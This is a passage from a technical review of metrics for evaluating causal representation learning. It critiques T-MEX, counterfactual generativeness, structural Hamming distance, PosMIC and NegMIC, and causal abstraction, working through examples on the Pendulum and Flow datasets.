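| trained for 50,001 steps | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| trained for 51 steps | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| fully trained, then corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The fully trained code has an R² of 0.75 for Z2 and 0.80 for Z3, exactly what the equations imply for a pure copy of Z1. These values are high because the factors are dependent. The corrupted code is the trained code plus 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3. Its R² for Z1 is still 0.94, and its R² values for Z2 and Z3 are lower than the trained code's, which makes it look purer. But T-MEX gives it the worst possible score for Z2 and Z3, the two factors it should not contain.

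This small impurity affects the estimate. The R² values in the last row are consistent with a trained code close to −Z1. Adjusting for the corrupted version of such a code would give an estimated effect of T on Y of 1.22 instead of 1, partly because Y causes Z2. The paper reports that T-MEX closely tracks the error in the estimated effect, though this simulation compares only three networks.

A second experiment used 44 videos of ants in groups of three, from a randomised trial of exposure to a pathogen. The researchers trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise grooming, with different settings and random starting points, and used the predicted labels to estimate the effect of exposure on grooming. A good classifier's predictions should depend on what the ants do, and should not vary with exposure when the behaviour is the same. Among classifiers that were more than 80 percent accurate, those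 that passed this test had smaller errors in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers all used the same videos and image features and so were not independent.

T-MEX counts failures without measuring how serious they are. With enough data, a test will detect even a trace of another factor, so a slightly impure code can fail on 100,000 images after passing on 1,000. The test in these experiments also detects only changes in averages, so it could miss a code that becomes noisier as the light moves but keeps the same average.

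### Codes that control one part of the image

Testing whether a code controls the output means changing the code for one particular image and asking a counterfactual question, such as what the scene would have looked like with a different background. Komanduri and colleagues give the standard calculation, which is to infer the noise that fits the observed case, intervene, and then recompute everything else with the same noise. In the model Y = 0.8·X + 0.6·N₂, for example, observing X = 1 and Y = 2 implies N₂ = 2. Had X been 2, Y would have been 2.8, although the mean of Y under do(X = 2) is only 1.6.

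Reddy and colleagues propose a score called counterfactual generativeness. For each factor, they measure how changing the codes assigned to that factor affects the generated image, and how changing all the other codes affects it. The score is the absolute difference between these two effects, averaged over factors. For example, if changing the background codes alters the probability of seeing a given background by 0.9, and changing the other codes alters it by 0.1, the background contributes 0.8 to the average.

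Because the formula takes the absolute value, the contribution is also 0.8 if the two effects are swapped and the wrong codes control the background. This can happen when two codes copy the pendulum's angle but the decoder uses only one of them. If the unused copy is assigned to the angle, its effect is 0 and that of the other codes is large, so the score is high. Keeping the sign of the difference would expose the error.

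Shen and colleagues present their evidence as images. They compared DEAR, their model with a causal graph over its codes, with a β-VAE trained on the same labels but with an independent prior. When they changed the code for pendulum angle and held the others fixed, only the angle changed in DEAR's images, while the shadow's length also changed in the β-VAE's. When they intervened on the angle and let DEAR's graph update the other codes, the shadow changed accordingly, as it should.

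The contrast is good evidence that DEAR's codes control separate parts of the image. It is much weaker evidence that DEAR learned the direction from cause to effect, because Shen and colleagues gave the model the true graph for this experiment.

### Counting correct arrows

When a model learns its own graph, that graph can be compared with the true one arrow by arrow. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the smallest number of edits that turn the learned graph into the true one. The true positive rate is the share of true arrows that the model found, and the false discovery rate is the share of learned arrows that are false. Suppose a model finds three of Pendulum's four arrows and adds a false one from pendulum angle to light angle. Its true positive rate is 75 percent, its false discovery rate is 25 percent and its SHD is 2, because correcting the graph means adding the missing arrow and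 deleting the false one.

An SHD of 0 is less impressive when the model was given part of the structure. Shen and colleagues report that DEAR recovered Pendulum's true structure when given only the causal ordering, a list in which causes come before their effects. But the ordering of four factors allows six arrows at most and fixes the direction of each, so DEAR only had to discard two.

Using SHD also assumes that each code represents the factor it is named after. Suppose the two Pendulum angles were independent and normal with equal variance, and an encoder returned their sum and difference instead. The sum and difference would also be independent, and the shadow's length and position would each depend on both. The graph over the codes would have the same four arrows as the true graph, and its SHD would be 0, even though no code would represent either angle alone.

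*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* demonstrates the problem with 100 simulated models of three factors. One code mixed the first two factors, and the other two each copied a single factor. When run on the codes, LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers causal direction from linear data with non-normal noise, found the correct graph in 77 of the 100 models.

The 77 percent figure shouldn't be read as typical, because the noise in the simulation was tiny. Its multipliers were between 0.005 and 0.02, while the other coefficients ranged from 1 to 10. Assuming the random terms had equal variances, the mixed code had a correlation above 0.999 with the factor it was meant to copy. The experiment shows that an entangled representation can have a perfect graph, but not how often a badly entangled one would.

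### PosMIC and NegMIC step by step

PosMIC and NegMIC, which Zhu and colleagues propose, measure how much information the causal layer passes in each direction. Both require the true graph, which the researcher uses to divide the factors into causes and effects. The calculation of PosMIC then goes as follows:

1. Encode the images and set the codes for the effects to zero.
2. Run the causal layer, which refills those codes from the codes for the causes.
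3. Compute MIC between each refilled code and the true value of its factor, and average over the effects.

For NegMIC, one sets the codes for the causes to zero, runs the layer and computes MIC between the resulting codes and the true causes. If no arrow leads from an effect to a cause, the layer cannot use the effects to restore the codes for the causes, so these stay the same for every image and their MIC is 0. High values of PosMIC and low values of NegMIC are therefore better. PosTIC and NegTIC use TIC in the same way.

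The two scores combine into a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · PosMIC · (1 − NegMIC) / (PosMIC + 1 − NegMIC).

For example, suppose u1 is a coin toss and u2 copies it with a 10% chance of error. Suppose also that an encoder returns both bits perfectly, and that the causal layer has at most one arrow, which copies one code into the other.

| Arrow in the causal layer | MIC | PosMIC | NegMIC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
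| from u1 to u2 (correct) | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.69 |
| from u2 to u1 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIC is the same in all three rows, but the new scores identify the correct arrow. PosMIC is only 0.53 for the correct model because the layer cannot restore the random errors in u2. The highest possible PosMIC therefore depends on the noise in the data, so a score of 0.53 can be perfect on one data set and poor on another.

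PosMIC measures how well the model predicts the effects from the causes, and NegMIC measures how well it predicts the causes from the effects. Despite the zeroing, PosMIC doesn't measure a response to an intervention in the usual sense. Under do(shadow length = 0), the length would stay at zero, but here the layer overwrites the zero. The researcher supplies the knowledge of which factors are causes. If someone relabelled u2 as the cause, the first two rows of the table would swap scores, with the same data and models.

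### Right and wrong graphs in CausalVAE

Zhu and colleagues justified the new scores with the experiment described earlier, in which plain MIC and TIC correlated only weakly with the accuracy of CausalVAE's graph. The new scores correlated more strongly and in the expected directions. PosMIC and PosTIC rose with the true positive rate, while NegMIC and NegTIC rose with the false discovery rate and SHD.

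This result partly follows from how the scores are defined. An effect without an incoming arrow cannot be refilled, so deleting true arrows must lower PosMIC. Likewise, NegMIC stays low when a cause has no incoming arrow. The experiment confirms that the scores respond to the layer's arrows, but computing the scores requires the true graph, which could be compared with the learned one directly. Unlike SHD, PosMIC also checks whether the arrows carry useful information about the factors.

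MIC depends on how a code and a factor vary together, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong when they also argue from theory that it reflects only the distribution of each factor by itself. Their conclusion that MIC cannot evaluate the causal graph still holds for the reasons given earlier.

### The Pendulum scores

The table gives their main results on Pendulum, in percent.

| Model | Labels used | MIC | PosMIC | NegMIC | F1 |
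|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE | all | 95.1 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| CausalVAE | 10% | 64.7 | 39.4 | 37.6 | 48.3 |
| ConditionVAE | all | 93.8 | 36.5 | 34.6 | 46.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | none | 86.6 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 56.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 10% | 94.6 | 70.2 | 41.2 | 63.9 |
| β-VAE | none | 22.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 | 33.2 |

CausalVAE with all labels and Zhu and colleagues' model with 10 percent of them have almost the same MIC, but their PosMIC differs by 17 points. Without labels, Zhu and colleagues' model has no clear advantage over CausalVAE in PosMIC. The scores are 54.1 and 53.0, respectively, each with a reported uncertainty of 4.5.

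The small gap between PosMIC and NegMIC is more worrying, because CausalVAE's causal layer appears to pass nearly as much information from effects to causes as from causes to effects. On Flow the two scores are even closer, at 45.1 and 43.3. Even the best model in the table has a NegMIC of 41.2, while a correct graph should give 0.

False arrows could explain this, but so could the way MIC works. MIC depends only on the order of the values, so a cause refilled through an arrow with a weight of 0.001 gets the same score as one refilled through an arrow with a weight of 1. Training that only penalises cycles can easily leave such small weights behind. The procedure may also leak information. As Zhu and colleagues write CausalVAE's layer, each code is a function of its parents plus its own ε. A cause without parents consists entirely of its ε, so adding ε back after the zeroing would restore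 the cause without any false arrow. The paper doesn't specify whether the calculation does this.

The same question applies to the scores for models without a causal layer. ConditionVAE and β-VAE have nothing that could refill a zeroed code, so their PosMIC should be 0. The paper reports 36.5 and 21.2 but doesn't explain how these values were obtained. Without an explanation, the absolute values of PosMIC and NegMIC are hard to trust, and so are comparisons between models with and without a causal layer.

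Removing one part of Zhu and colleagues' training method suggests that NegMIC is sensitive to backward arrows, which run from effects to causes. That part swaps the effect codes between two images after the causal layer and trains the model to treat the result as counterfactual, which should discourage backward arrows. Without it, NegMIC rose from 40.2 to 46.3, while PosMIC fell only from 54.1 to 52.6.

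A low NegMIC can also mean that a model has learned nothing. Of the models Zhu and colleagues tested on Pendulum, LadderVAE has the lowest NegMIC, 14.2, but its plain MIC is only 22.4. They acknowledge that an untrained network might get a perfect NegMIC, and they introduced F1 for this reason. F1 helps, but it can still overrate weak models. A model with 0.2 on both PosMIC and NegMIC gets an F1 of 0.32, about the same as β-VAE's.

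### Errors that PosMIC and NegMIC miss

A causal layer can have a perfect PosMIC and still predict the wrong effects. Suppose the light is overhead and the layer refills the code for shadow length with the pendulum's angle. The true length is a function of the angle, so with unlimited data their MIC is 1. But the refilled code is negative when the pendulum swings left, so the decoder would receive a negative length. A layer that shortened the shadow whenever it should lengthen it would not score lower either, because reversing the order of the values leaves MIC unchanged.

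Some false arrows don't affect either score. Pendulum's four factors allow 12 arrows. Four run from causes to effects, four run from effects to causes, and four connect the two angles with each other or the two shadow quantities with each other. When both codes in one of these last pairs are zero, an arrow between them carries no information.

Flow is harder to divide into causes and effects, because the water height is an effect of the ball's size and a cause of the stream. Zhu and colleagues group it with the effects. If the layer refills all codes in one pass, it computes the stream from a water height of zero. This can penalise a correct layer. Suppose the layer computes the stream by multiplying the height by a number that depends on the hole, and a height code of zero stands for an empty cup. The stream is then zero in every image, so its MIC is 0.

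Zero is a questionable choice for this reason. Zhu and colleagues warn in their appendix that an arbitrary replacement value may not be meaningful. They avoid the problem in training by swapping codes between real images, but their scores still use zero. Shuffling the codes between images would destroy the same information while keeping every value realistic.

Another problem is that the best-match rule Zhu and colleagues use for models trained without labels may match a cause and its effect to the same code. Zeroing that code to remove the effect would then erase the cause as well.

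For photographs, even the causal graph used as ground truth is an assumption. For CelebA, Zhu and colleagues treat age and gender as causes of baldness and beard, and gender and smiling as causes of open eyes. Some of these arrows are more plausible than others, but matching any of them raises a model's PosMIC score.

### Comparing the model with the world

Detecting wrong arrows requires a comparison with interventions on the world. The definition of causal abstraction that Saulus and colleagues use makes this comparison precise. It requires a map from states of the detailed system to states of the simple model, and another from interventions on the detailed system to interventions on the simple model. For every intervention under consideration, intervening on the detailed system and then translating the outcome must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and applying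 it to the simple model.

For Pendulum, the detailed system is the program that draws the scenes, and the encoder translates its states into codes. Suppose the program moves a hanging rod to 30 degrees under an overhead light and redraws the scene. An encoder whose codes equal the factors then returns the values for the new shadow. Setting the angle code to 30 degrees inside the network should produce the same shadow codes, but if all the causal arrows are reversed, the shadow codes stay at 0.

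The test result also depends on the starting conditions. A layer that did not represent the light at all would pass as long as the light stayed overhead. Saulus and colleagues cite a stricter definition by Beckers and Halpern, which excludes this case by requiring agreement for every distribution of the starting conditions. In practice, one would move the light and repeat the comparison over many scenes, setting each factor in turn.
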